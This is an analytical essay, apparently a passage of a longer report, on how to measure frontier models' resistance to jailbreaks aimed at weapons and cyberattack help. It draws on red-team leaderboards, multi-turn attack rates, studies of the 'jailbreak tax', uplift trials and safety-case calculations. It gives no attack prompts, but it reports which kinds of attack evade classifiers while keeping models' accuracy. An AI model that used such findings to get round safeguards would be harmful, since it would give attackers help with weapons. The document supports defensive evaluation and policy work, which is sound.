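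FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of breaking the two strongest models, if it can be done this way at all, at more than $14,000. That figure comes from the same rule of three. The researchers found no successful attacks, so they calculated the cost from the largest number that chance could plausibly have hidden, which is about three. The result depends on how much they searched. If they had drawn 10,000 attacks and still found nothing, the figure would have been about ten times as high, even though neither model had changed. Their tables give the same $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where random search also found nothing.

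The same rule applies to hours of testing. Invited testers found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, which implies, at 95 percent confidence, that their rate of success was no more than about one per 1,600 hours. This calculation assumes that each hour's result is independent of the others, which is a poor assumption because testers learn as they go.

### Attackers who learn from each attempt

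The limit of 0.3 percent applies to an attacker who draws attacks at random. A real attacker learns from each attempt and adjusts the next one. A lock with eight dials of ten digits each has 100 million combinations, so someone trying them at random would need about 100 million attempts on average. If the lock clicked whenever one dial was right, the same person could set the dials one at a time and would need at most 80 attempts. The share of combinations that open the lock is the same in both cases, but each failed attempt reveals more when the lock clicks.

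Safeguards usually give an attacker some information, though not much, and the attacker can also try techniques that are not on FAR.AI's list. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that adapt to a particular model because running them across so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The clean records of Claude and GPT therefore cover only fixed attacks, the kind least likely to succeed against them.

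Experience alone makes a large difference. An expert built attacks without tailoring them to the models tested, and on Grok 4.5, 77 percent of them were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3 percent of random attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 and 1.8 percent.

The network equipment company Cisco measured the effect of persistence on 15 closed models from five developers. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the team sent about 30,000 single prompts and then nearly 7,000 attacks over longer conversations, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that the success rate rose from 2.19 to 11.16 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74 to 24.68 percent against GPT-5.4. The rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18 to 73 percent.

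Amazon's models were an exception, as all three did better in the longer conversations than on single prompts. Cisco's results show that a ranking based on single prompts can be wrong. But Cisco counted individual successes, not universal jailbreaks, so its rates do not measure how often an attacker could get a whole course of weapons advice. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched a public tracker of its own results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found the same weakness in safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which failed under sustained pressure.

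A model's resistance to attack also depends on settings that a user may never notice. Cisco found that turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of longer attacks by about 45 percentage points. FAR.AI tested most models at or near their highest reasoning level, which generally makes them harder to break. A consumer on a cheaper or faster setting may be using a system that is easier to break than the one in the table.

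Experts with automated tools have still broken the strongest systems.

### Expert hours as a measure of progress

If testers can nearly always break a system, the time they need is a better measure of its safeguards than whether they succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, has tested safeguards this way with several developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. In the report's comparison of two models released six months apart, finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on the newer one.

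In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads this work, said the expert time needed to break the safeguards had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Ten minutes of expert work is an easy way on almost any reading of the requirement, but 7 hours is harder to classify. At the $520 an hour that Anthropic's bounty implied, 7 hours would cost $3,640, or about 7 percent of the budget of Karnofsky's attacker. The novice would still have to find an expert willing to do the work.

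Two models are too few to establish a trend, and AISI says the increase applies to certain models and kinds of request. The gains do not seem to come automatically with better models. Davies found that scores on general capability tests explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as attributing the differences mainly to how much effort and money each company put into its defences. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation, because the four models it compared were all flagships of leading companies but differed greatly in resistance.

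Testers also get faster as they learn, share methods and build tools, so an expert hour in 2026 probably achieves more than one in 2025. If better tools doubled a tester's speed, an unchanged safeguard would take half as long to break, and for the public's purposes it would be half as strong. A developer that quotes an old figure for expert time is therefore probably overstating how long its safeguard would now take to break.

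### What FAR.AI's minimum standard claims

Alongside its results, FAR.AI published a standard that requires developers to have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards. Those safeguards must prevent any known or easily discovered attack of the listed kinds from reliably getting operational help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. The standard is meant to show when a model's safeguards are weak, not to establish that they are strong.

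The first half of the claim is well supported. A model fails the standard when an attack succeeds, and a successful attack is stronger evidence than an unsuccessful one. The attacks require few resources and mostly derive from public material, which is close to what "easy" ought to mean. Since other companies' released models withstood the same attacks, a developer that fails cannot claim that the problem is unsolvable. However, a failure in one domain, such as cyberattacks, is not conclusive evidence about another.

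The standard leaves out adaptive attacks and techniques nobody has listed, and it covers only about a thousandth of a percent of the possible combinations of listed techniques. FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

Google DeepMind disputed how much even a failed test shows. Rohin Shah, who directs its work on the safety of advanced AI, said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is right that severity varies, and FAR.AI measured it only in part. But the standard is not presented as comprehensive, and differences in severity do not explain why two competitors' models resisted all 1,500 attacks.

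Public evidence of failure is also incomplete. Adam Gleave and a co-author argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers may not feel safe reporting jailbreaks, because looking for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies and legal protections for security research may not cover it. Gleave runs FAR.AI and so has an interest in better access for testers, but the point holds regardless of that interest. If people who break a model's safeguards don't report it, a developer cannot treat the absence of public reports as evidence that the safeguards have held.

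Passing the standard may become weaker evidence over time that a model is hard to break. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication so they could fix the weaknesses it had found. Peng and colleagues showed that a classifier trained on examples of an attack resists that attack far better than it resists altered versions. A developer could therefore train on the listed techniques and pass the next round without becoming much harder to break by other means. FAR.AI says it will revise the attacks as methods change, and it will have to do so faster than developers can train against the old ones.

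## Whether a jailbroken answer gives real help

A tester who gets past a model's safeguards has shown that the model will answer, but the answer may be vague, incomplete or wrong. Karnofsky's commitment concerns help with making a weapon, so a jailbreak that produces only bad advice might not breach it. A novice would struggle to spot the errors and could waste months acting on them.

Jailbreaking may plausibly make a model's answers worse. An attacker often has to disguise or distort a request to get it past the filters, so the model has to work out what the request means as well as how to answer it. Anthropic relied on this effect in May 2025, when it expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be rare and expected any that did appear to weaken the model's answers, which would reduce the risk further. It made a similar argument about attackers who need help only briefly.

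### The jailbreak tax

Grading weapons advice takes rare expertise, and a grader also needs to know how well the model would have answered without the jailbreak. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems and some harder maths problems. They instructed or trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse one subject or the other. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to be about things like bombs, so that the model's safety training made it refuse. To check that odd wording alone did not confuse the model, they kept only problems it could still solve when reworded to be about unicorns or magic potions.

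They then tried eight jailbreaks and measured what they called the jailbreak tax, the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses under a jailbreak:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

Normal accuracy is the model's score before the researchers made it refuse. Jailbroken accuracy is its score on only the questions that the jailbreak got it to answer. If a model normally gets 80 percent right and gets 60 percent right under a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is 25 percent, because the model has lost a quarter of its normal accuracy.

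The worst jailbreak cut the middle-sized Llama model's accuracy on school maths by 91 percent, from about 94 percent to about 8. Others barely reduced accuracy. One of these overrode the researchers' instruction to refuse, which shows that the refusals had not damaged the model's ability. That attack would be of little use against a commercial model, whose refusals come from training. Another attack largely preserved accuracy but got answers to fewer than a fifth of the biology questions in one test.

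How much a jailbreak helps an attacker therefore depends on both the tax and how often the jailbreak works. Suppose one jailbreak works on 20 percent of questions with no loss of accuracy, and another works on 99 percent with a tax of 26 percent, the highest that Nikolić and colleagues found for Claude. The first gives an attacker 20 percent of the correct answers that an unprotected model would give, and the second about 73 percent. Across the jailbreaks they tested, success rates did not predict the tax. The tax was no smaller for larger models, and it was not consistently higher for harder maths problems.

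### Anthropic's trial with a supplied jailbreak

Anthropic tested the effect on people. It recruited 24 novices with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience, and asked them to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. They had up to 16 hours, spread over two or three days. Anthropic divided them into three equal groups:

- The first group had only internet search.
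- The second also had a helpful-only model.
- The third had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak for them, which an expert red-teamer had developed.

People with extensive biosecurity experience graded the plans. The helpful-only group scored significantly higher than the other two groups, while the jailbreak group scored about the same as the internet-only group. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak significantly degraded the model's capabilities, but cautioned against assuming that all jailbreaks do.

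Eight people per group is enough to detect a large effect but not a moderate one. Anthropic published the group scores only as a chart, but its two-day planning trial with an unprotected Claude Opus 4 indicates how much scores vary. In that trial, the group with the model averaged 38 points more than the internet group, and its own score had a margin of plus or minus 13 points. The table gives the chance that a trial with eight people per group would find a statistically significant difference from the internet group, assuming that the 13 points are a standard deviation and that the other groups varied as much.

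| Real gain from the jailbroken model | Share of the unprotected model's 38-point gain | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | About a quarter | About 30% |
| 19 points | Half | About 78% |
| 29 points | About three quarters | About 98% |

A trial of this size would therefore usually fail to detect any benefit from a jailbreak that kept a quarter of the model's benefit. If the 13 points are instead the uncertainty in the group's average, individual scores varied more and the trial would be even less likely to detect it.

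The gap between the second and third groups is better evidence because it reached significance, which with so few people takes a difference of about 14 points on the same assumptions. The participants with the jailbreak clearly got much less out of the model than those who could use it freely, but bad answers may not be the only reason. The third group had technical trouble reaching the model and the tool at first, and Anthropic gave them an extra day to make up for it. Their poor result counts more strongly against the jailbreak if the extra day more than made up for the lost time, but if the tool stayed awkward to use, that explains some of the gap.

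Even a trial this small was unusual. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, listed only Anthropic as having run any human uplift trial.

### Partial scores and lost accuracy

In Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons, answers that passed usually contained less detail than a helpful-only model's answers. The table gives the average number of rubric points for each of the eight questions.

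| Question | Pass mark | Passing jailbroken answers | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

Across the eight questions, the jailbroken answers earned about 69 percent as many points as the helpful-only ones. Much of that gap probably comes from the challenge's rules, under which testers moved on to the next question as soon as they passed, as Anthropic acknowledged. On six of the questions, the average jailbroken score was within 0.2 points of the pass mark. An attacker could keep asking for more after reaching that mark.

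The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because the jailbreak averages include only answers that passed, while the helpful-only averages include weak answers as well. This may explain why the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unprotected model's on the second question. The table shows that the testers got a substantial share of the detail, but not how much they could have got.

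A test with known answers avoids the problem of testers stopping early. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Without a jailbreak, it got 74.2 percent right. Under two attacks of a kind that had beaten Anthropic's older classifiers, it got 32.3 and 49 percent right, for jailbreak taxes of about 56 and 34 percent.

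Those taxes understate the damage to the model's accuracy, because each question has four options and guessing alone should score 25 percent. The first attack removed about 85 percent of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. Because of this difference, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find attacks that reduce accuracy less.

### Stronger models lose less

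In May 2026 a team at Anthropic published a much larger test, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bounty hunters and professional red-teamers, to five Claude models. They tested the models on five sets of multiple-choice questions: GPQA Diamond, WMDP's biology questions, the text questions from the virology test VCT, and two sets on laboratory protocols and DNA cloning. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, to imitate an attacker who works at getting good answers.

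| Model | GPQA Diamond, normal | GPQA Diamond, jailbroken | Average tax on all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

Zhu and colleagues report the first and last averages, and the others can be calculated from their accuracy figures. The weakest model lost about a third of its accuracy, and the strongest lost less than a tenth. On the laboratory protocol questions, the strongest model lost no accuracy on average.

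The DNA cloning questions were an exception, and they show a weakness in the tax as a measure of danger. With more reasoning, Opus 4.6's normal score on them rose from 75.8 to 97 percent, and its jailbroken score rose from 62.7 to 73.2 percent. Its tax therefore rose from about 17 to 25 percent, even though an attacker would have got more correct answers.

Whether a jailbroken model can guide a novice depends on how good its answers are, not on how much the jailbreak worsened them. At maximum reasoning, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets. It also scored 13 points higher on GPQA Diamond than an unjailbroken Opus 4 did in tests by Cunningham and colleagues, though the two teams prompted their models differently. Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards.

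The same problem affects red-teaming rules that count an answer as harmful only if it has at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Suppose that, without safeguards, an old model gives 6 useful details and a new one gives 14. A jailbroken answer with 6.5 details from the new model would not count as harmful, although it gives the attacker more than the old model could.

The paper's most worrying result concerns an automated attack that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed. In a test with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that Anthropic protected with classifiers, 92 to 100 percent of the exchanges that used the attack got past the classifier. The attack reduced those models' accuracy by less than 5 percent, and by only 2 percent for Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning. Versions that evaded the classifier better did not lower accuracy more. The attack is therefore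 a counterexample to the idea that stronger classifiers force attackers to use disguises that do more damage to the model's accuracy.

### Limits of the 2026 test

Most of the 28 jailbreaks cannot get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the low average tax includes many attacks that would no longer work. Among the attacks that did evade the classifiers, a few elaborate ones got 52 to 92 percent of exchanges through but lowered the model's accuracy by about a third.

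Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and used harmless questions on the assumption that jailbreaks would affect harmful ones similarly. Multiple-choice questions also make the attacker's task easier, because the model has to recognise a correct answer instead of producing one. The researchers could choose the best of ten ways of asking because they had the answers. A novice with a real weapons question has no answer key, but could use public science questions to find the best way of asking.

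Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, researchers had a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 work through open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating work to other copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks cut its score by 40 percent on average, with losses from 1.7 to 75.6 percent. On single questions, the same model had lost 8 to 15 percent. However, the researchers had only roughly adapted the jailbreaks to this kind of work, so a determined attacker might do better. The jailbreaks also failed to keep up their disguise in many runs, which a real monitor might have noticed.

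A jailbreak may therefore barely weaken a model's answers to questions but greatly weaken its work on a whole project. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes rating the two effects separately. It would also rate how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are and how many people can obtain it. The proposal followed a dispute in June over a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks. The US government thought the jailbreak serious enough to bar foreign nationals from using the model, while Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The two sides had no agreed way to measure how much it helped an attacker.

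### Why the two papers disagree about stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues found in 2025 that the jailbreak tax was no smaller for larger models, but a year later Zhu and colleagues found that it clearly was. The most likely explanation is that the models in the first study were not strong enough to show the effect. Their largest Llama model normally scored 82.8 percent on WMDP's biology questions, almost the same as the 82.2 percent scored by Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the 2026 paper. Both results can be right if the tax starts to fall only above roughly that level.

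Zhu and colleagues also found signs of how this happens in the models' answers on GPQA Diamond. The weaker models often failed to work out what a disguised request said, so they never got as far as the scientific problem. Stronger models could read disguised requests that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that added more text reduced accuracy more, which fits the idea that the disguise gives the model extra work.

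The choice of attacks may also explain why overall losses are lower in the 2026 paper. The largest losses in 2025 came from methods in which another language model rewrote the context around each question. The 2026 paper applied each jailbreak as a fixed template, which probably damages the question less. The choice of attacks cannot explain the trend from Haiku to Opus, because every model was tested with the same jailbreaks.

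Anthropic's trial is compatible with both papers, since it tested one jailbreak on a 2025 model and some jailbreaks make a model's answers much worse. It also measured what a person does with the answers, which multiple-choice scores leave out. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices several mid-2025 models for written and computer-based biology tasks. Access to the models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, but the best model working alone scored higher than they did on most of the tests. A novice using a jailbroken model might similarly get less help from it than Zhu and colleagues' scores suggest.

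### What degraded answers can still support

When a developer finds that a particular jailbreak makes a particular model much worse at a particular task, it can first fix other jailbreaks that weaken the model less. It can also reasonably say that someone using that jailbreak would get less help, at least until the developer releases a stronger model. But it can't assume that the next jailbreak will weaken the model as much.

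Even a small tax can matter in a long project. Suppose a novice needs ten correct answers and the model normally gets each one right 90 percent of the time. The chance that all ten are right is about 35 percent. A tax of 2 percent lowers it to about 28 percent, and a tax of 7.7 percent lowers it to about 16 percent. This calculation treats the errors as independent and assumes the novice never asks again, so a persistent attacker would do better.

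Wrong answers that look right may hinder an attacker more than refusals do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a determined user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a misleading answer may pursue an approach that fails. Their participants were badly overconfident, and those with models scored only about 45 percent on answers they said they were completely sure of. However, 83 percent of the participants with models tried to check the models' answers.

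The jailbreak tax also applies only where an attacker needs a jailbreak. Nearly 90 percent of Zhang and colleagues' participants with model access gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. This doesn't prove that the safeguards never got in their way, and the tasks tested biology, not weapons planning. Still, if a question useful to an attacker looks harmless enough to pass the filters, the attacker gets the model's best answer.

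Anthropic has become less confident that jailbreaks degrade a model's capabilities. In May 2025 it wrote that most jailbreaks appeared to do so, often very significantly. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it wrote "many" instead of "most" and added that this was based on limited testing. Three months later, Zhu and colleagues advised developers not to rely on a meaningful loss of capability when arguing that a frontier model is safe. They also advised against discounting the help a jailbroken model gives without testing that combination of model, jailbreak and task.

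### A better trial

The strongest model that Zhu and colleagues tested was Opus 4.6, which predates Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-6.2. A developer that wants credit for degraded answers on its current models could repeat Anthropic's three-group trial, using whichever jailbreak degrades answers least among those known to get past the deployed filters. All three groups should have the same amount of time, and the participants with the jailbreak should have enough practice to use it well.

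The groups would need to be larger. With the spread assumed earlier, about 28 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point gain. If the jailbreak and internet groups then had the same average score, the 95 percent interval for the true difference would extend about 7 points either way, compared with 14 points for groups of eight. Three groups of 28 would require 84 people for a few days of written work, a smaller undertaking than the Active Site laboratory trial.

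A written plan tests only the start of a project. The trial should also include harmless tasks in which something goes wrong partway through and the participant has to come back for advice, because Anthropic thinks novices need that kind of help most. Outside researchers could run such a trial, but they would need the helpful-only model for comparison. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to provide that access.

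## Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Red teams report their results as hours, dollars and success rates, which don't measure the chance of harm. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break may be enough if nobody with the skill wants a weapon, but may give very little protection once somebody posts the method online. To judge whether the public is safe enough, a developer also has to estimate how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much the model would improve their chances.

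A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Some risk always remains. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, developers of safety-critical systems must document what they did about the remaining risks, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept them or spend more on reducing them. For weapons help from a chatbot, the risk owner is in practice the company that wants to release the model.

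### The UK institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a five-step process that starts with what the safeguards must prevent and ends with a decision about whether the evidence is sufficient. The process does not specify how good the test results have to be. In a later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute called it a key challenge to determine which measurements to use and what values to require for a given level of risk.

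*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a hypothetical developer might argue that the remaining risk from its AI assistant is acceptable. Several of the institute's staff co-wrote the paper.

| The institute's step | What the developer does | What Clymer and colleagues' developer does |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | Says what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers it has in mind | Sets a limit on the extra harm from novices |
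| Plan the safeguards | Lists measures that block harmful answers, keep attackers out, and keep the other measures working | Uses refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, bans, a bounty and daily repairs |
| Gather evidence | Runs red-teaming and other tests, with third parties running or assessing some of them | Measures the effort of evading the safeguards and converts it into risk |
| Plan reassessment | Retests regularly as new jailbreaks appear | Red-teams continuously and corrects problems within a month |
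| Decide whether this is enough | Writes a justification and shares it for criticism | Assembles a tree of claims and evidence |

### A limit on harm and a measure of effort

The developer first chooses a threshold, *T*, for the harm it will accept, such as a number of deaths a year. Company policies mostly describe risk in words, so somebody has to turn a word like "low" into a number. The threshold applies to expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by its damage. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people therefore counts the same as 100 certain deaths a year, though many people would not find the two equally acceptable.

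Clymer and colleagues consider a novice attacker with less than $30,000, slightly less than Karnofsky's attacker has. They count a project as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

The red-team test has the usual grader and fixed set of harmful requests, which specialists in the threat select as representative. It gives the developer a curve for each red-teamer that relates time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

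Bans would interrupt the test, so the developer instead tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds to their score the time needed to get a new account past the identity checks. A different team measures how long this takes, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that hired testers can't use.

The developer wants the red team to do better than real novices would, so that the estimate errs towards caution. It hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them for success and makes sure they hold no shares in the company. It also drops contractors who do much worse than the others.

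### From hours to a chance of success

Clymer and colleagues convert effort into risk with what they call an uplift model. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year ($a$), the average damage from a successful one ($D$), and how long attackers keep going. They also estimate $p(t)$, the chance that an attempt lasting time $t$ succeeds. The annual risk is:

$$R = a \times D \times \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

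Here $f(t)$ describes how attempts vary in length, so the integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates $R$ for a world without the assistant and for one with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

The red-team results enter through the guarded assistant's version of $p(t)$:

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

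A novice using an unguarded model makes $Q$ requests a day, so $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. Getting those requests past the safeguards takes extra time $E(r)$, so a novice using the guarded model reaches the same chance of success that much later. Safeguards reduce the estimated risk because some attackers give up before then.

Even if a universal jailbreak takes 50 expert hours to find, the safeguard may barely reduce the risk. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours. If an unguarded model's help raises the chance of success linearly to 10 percent over that time, an attacker who spends 50 hours finding the jailbreak still has 990 hours for the project and finishes with a chance of about 9.5 percent.

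Safeguards are much more effective if most novices never find a jailbreak, or if repairs force them to search again. A novice who had to search twenty times, for 50 hours each time, would have only 40 hours left for the project and, by the same linear estimate, about a 0.4 percent chance of success. The hypothetical developer therefore retrains its classifiers every day on newly discovered jailbreaks.

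The uplift model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that attempts are independent, which fails when a published jailbreak helps every attacker at once. Another is that novices get a fixed number of requests fulfilled each day and gain little from more. In the example, experts put the useful maximum at three, which leaves out an attacker who stockpiles dozens of answers in one day. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of safety case is hard to make for threats that need only a few requests, and they leave threats that develop within days as an open problem.

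### An example with invented numbers

The following example replaces the time curves with plain percentages. All the numbers are invented except the 10 percent, which is Karnofsky's illustrative figure:

- Twenty people a year make a serious attempt.
- Without the model, 0.2 percent of attempts succeed.
- With an unguarded model, 10 percent succeed.
- With the guarded model, 5 percent of attackers get round the safeguards early enough to receive full help, and the rest do no better than they would without the model.

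The guarded success rate is then 5 percent of 10 percent plus 95 percent of 0.2 percent, or 0.69 percent.

| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.2% | 0.04 (one in 25 years) |
| Unguarded model | 10% | 2 |
| Guarded model | 0.69% | 0.138 (one in about 7 years) |

The guarded model adds 0.098 attacks a year, or about one a decade. The safeguards remove 95 percent of the danger the unguarded model would have added, but a developer whose threshold was one extra attack per century would still have to withhold the model.

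The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others as they were. The ranges are invented too.

| Input | Range | Extra attacks per year | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 to 200 | 0.01 to 0.98 | 100 |
| Share of attackers who get round the safeguards | 1% to 20% | 0.02 to 0.39 | 20 |
| Success with the unguarded model | 2% to 20% | 0.02 to 0.20 | 11 |
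| Success without the model | 0.02% to 2% | 0.10 to 0.08 | 1.25 |

The number of attempts affects the answer most, and no test of a model can measure it. Red-teaming informs only the second row. If the developer counts deaths instead of attacks, the damage per attack matters even more. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack killed 13 people, while Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19, at least half a million times as many.

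### When a jailbreak appears after release

An estimate made before release can suddenly become wrong, so Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak that appears on a chosen date and makes the safeguards stop working entirely. They run the simulation many times, with attackers beginning their projects at random times, and record how the annual rate of expected harm changes.

In their example, that rate takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers already at work need time to benefit from the better help and new ones start from nothing. The hypothetical developer promises to correct any dangerous deployment within one month, by restricting access if it can't repair the safeguards. That month starts when the developer notices the jailbreak, but the three months start when the jailbreak appears, so the correction comes too late if the jailbreak stays private for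 more than two months.

The simulation makes three assumptions of its own:

1. Once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves like the helpful-only model.
2. The rate at which an attacker's chance of success grows depends only on that attacker's current chance and on the assistant in use.
3. The jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts or when they start.

Assuming that a jailbroken model is as capable as a helpful-only one is cautious, because a jailbreak often makes the model's answers worse. The assumption is less pessimistic than it used to be, since Zhu and colleagues found an attack that reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2 percent. It understates the risk only if the developer has underestimated the helpful-only model, for instance by testing it with people who used it badly.

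The assumption about an attacker's progress can be wrong in either direction. Someone who has worked for five months with a guarded model might have a 1 percent chance of success, which they would have reached in one month with an unguarded model. When the jailbreak appears, the simulation treats this person as one month into a project with unguarded help. If reaching 10 percent with that help takes six months, they have five months to go. But someone who has finished the practical work and lacks only a few answers might need just weeks, while someone who has spent the five months on a hopeless approach might have to start again. If many attackers are waiting for a few answers, the real delay would be shorter than three months.

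The assumption about the number of attempts is the least plausible of the three. A widely reported jailbreak could attract people who had given up or had never thought they could get a weapon. If the added risk grew linearly, tripling the number of active attackers would cut the delay from three months to one, leaving no time to notice the problem. New attackers would take a while to become dangerous, so the real effect would be smaller at first. A developer could check this by rerunning the simulation with more attempts after the jailbreak.

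### The finished argument

The safety case combines all this in a tree of claims. The claim at the top is that the assistant does not raise the risk above the threshold, and it depends on three others:

- Helping novices along the one pathway under study is the only way the assistant could add that much risk.
- The risk along that pathway stays below the threshold while the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its policies.
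- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

This layout lets a critic see which claim each piece of evidence supports. It also shows how often the evidence is "expert assessment". Experts judge that no other pathway matters, that the test requests are representative, that the assumptions are cautious and that the inputs to the uplift model are high enough. A reader who doubts these judgments can check little besides the red-teaming.

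The evidence that the safeguards will stay in place is the developer's own policies and the judgement that outsiders are unlikely to have both the ability and the motive to remove them. But safeguards may also lapse without an outsider's involvement. An oversight at Anthropic caused the eleven-month gap in its classifiers on contractors' traffic that The Next Web reported. An equally long lapse in a consumer product would be almost four times the delay in the simulation.

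### Anthropic's seven threat variants

In its case for releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic listed seven ways an attacker might get sustained help and argued, without a numerical model, that each was rare or unlikely. The table compares these judgements with those in its February 2026 Risk Report.

| How the attacker gets help | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a public universal jailbreak | The most likely way, but rarely available | Rarely available |
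| Finds a private one | Unlikely | "Plausible" |
| Gets a private one from someone else | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Exploits a trusted user's exemption | Unlikely | Unlikely, "though not implausible" |
| Steals the model's weights | Very hard for "the vast majority" of attackers | Very hard for "the majority" |
| Uses a stolen copy that someone else has made available | Unlikely; Anthropic would have to miss it or fail to shut it down | Unlikely |
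| Asks questions that look harmless | Unlikely; the classifiers aim to block this | Unlikely; the classifiers limit how well it works |

Anthropic became less confident in several judgements over nine months. It changed its wording on exemptions as their number grew. By February one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 of them, a few hundred other users had their own, and Anthropic expected to grant more. Anthropic was also willing to serve models without the classifiers to people with US security clearances on the government's secret networks. In August 2026 it wrote, about harmless-looking questions, that sophisticated attackers know how to make "dangerous tasks look like ordinary research pursuits". This warning concerns experts more than novices, but it fits poorly with the word "unlikely".

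A list like this covers more pathways than Clymer and colleagues' calculation, which covers only one and leaves out the theft of weights. But a reader cannot work out the total risk from the list. If each of the six less likely ways had an independent 5 percent chance of giving some attacker sustained help in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 26 percent. At 1 percent each, it would be about 6 percent. Either figure could be called "unlikely", and Anthropic did not say what probability it meant.

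The numerical approach can mislead in a different way, because a result of 0.098 extra attacks a year looks like a measurement even though most of its inputs were guesses. Quoting the result without the ranges overstates how much is known.

### Ratings in the 2026 risk reports

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its new Risk Reports would "quantify risk" across its models. The first report gave its ratings in words, putting the company's contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons at "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones at "low", with substantial uncertainty.

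Anthropic applied the rating for known weapons to the risk its systems add on top of the risk from other developers' systems. It also applied the rating to the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The second test is more demanding because a company cannot meet it by pointing to a competitor whose model is just as dangerous.

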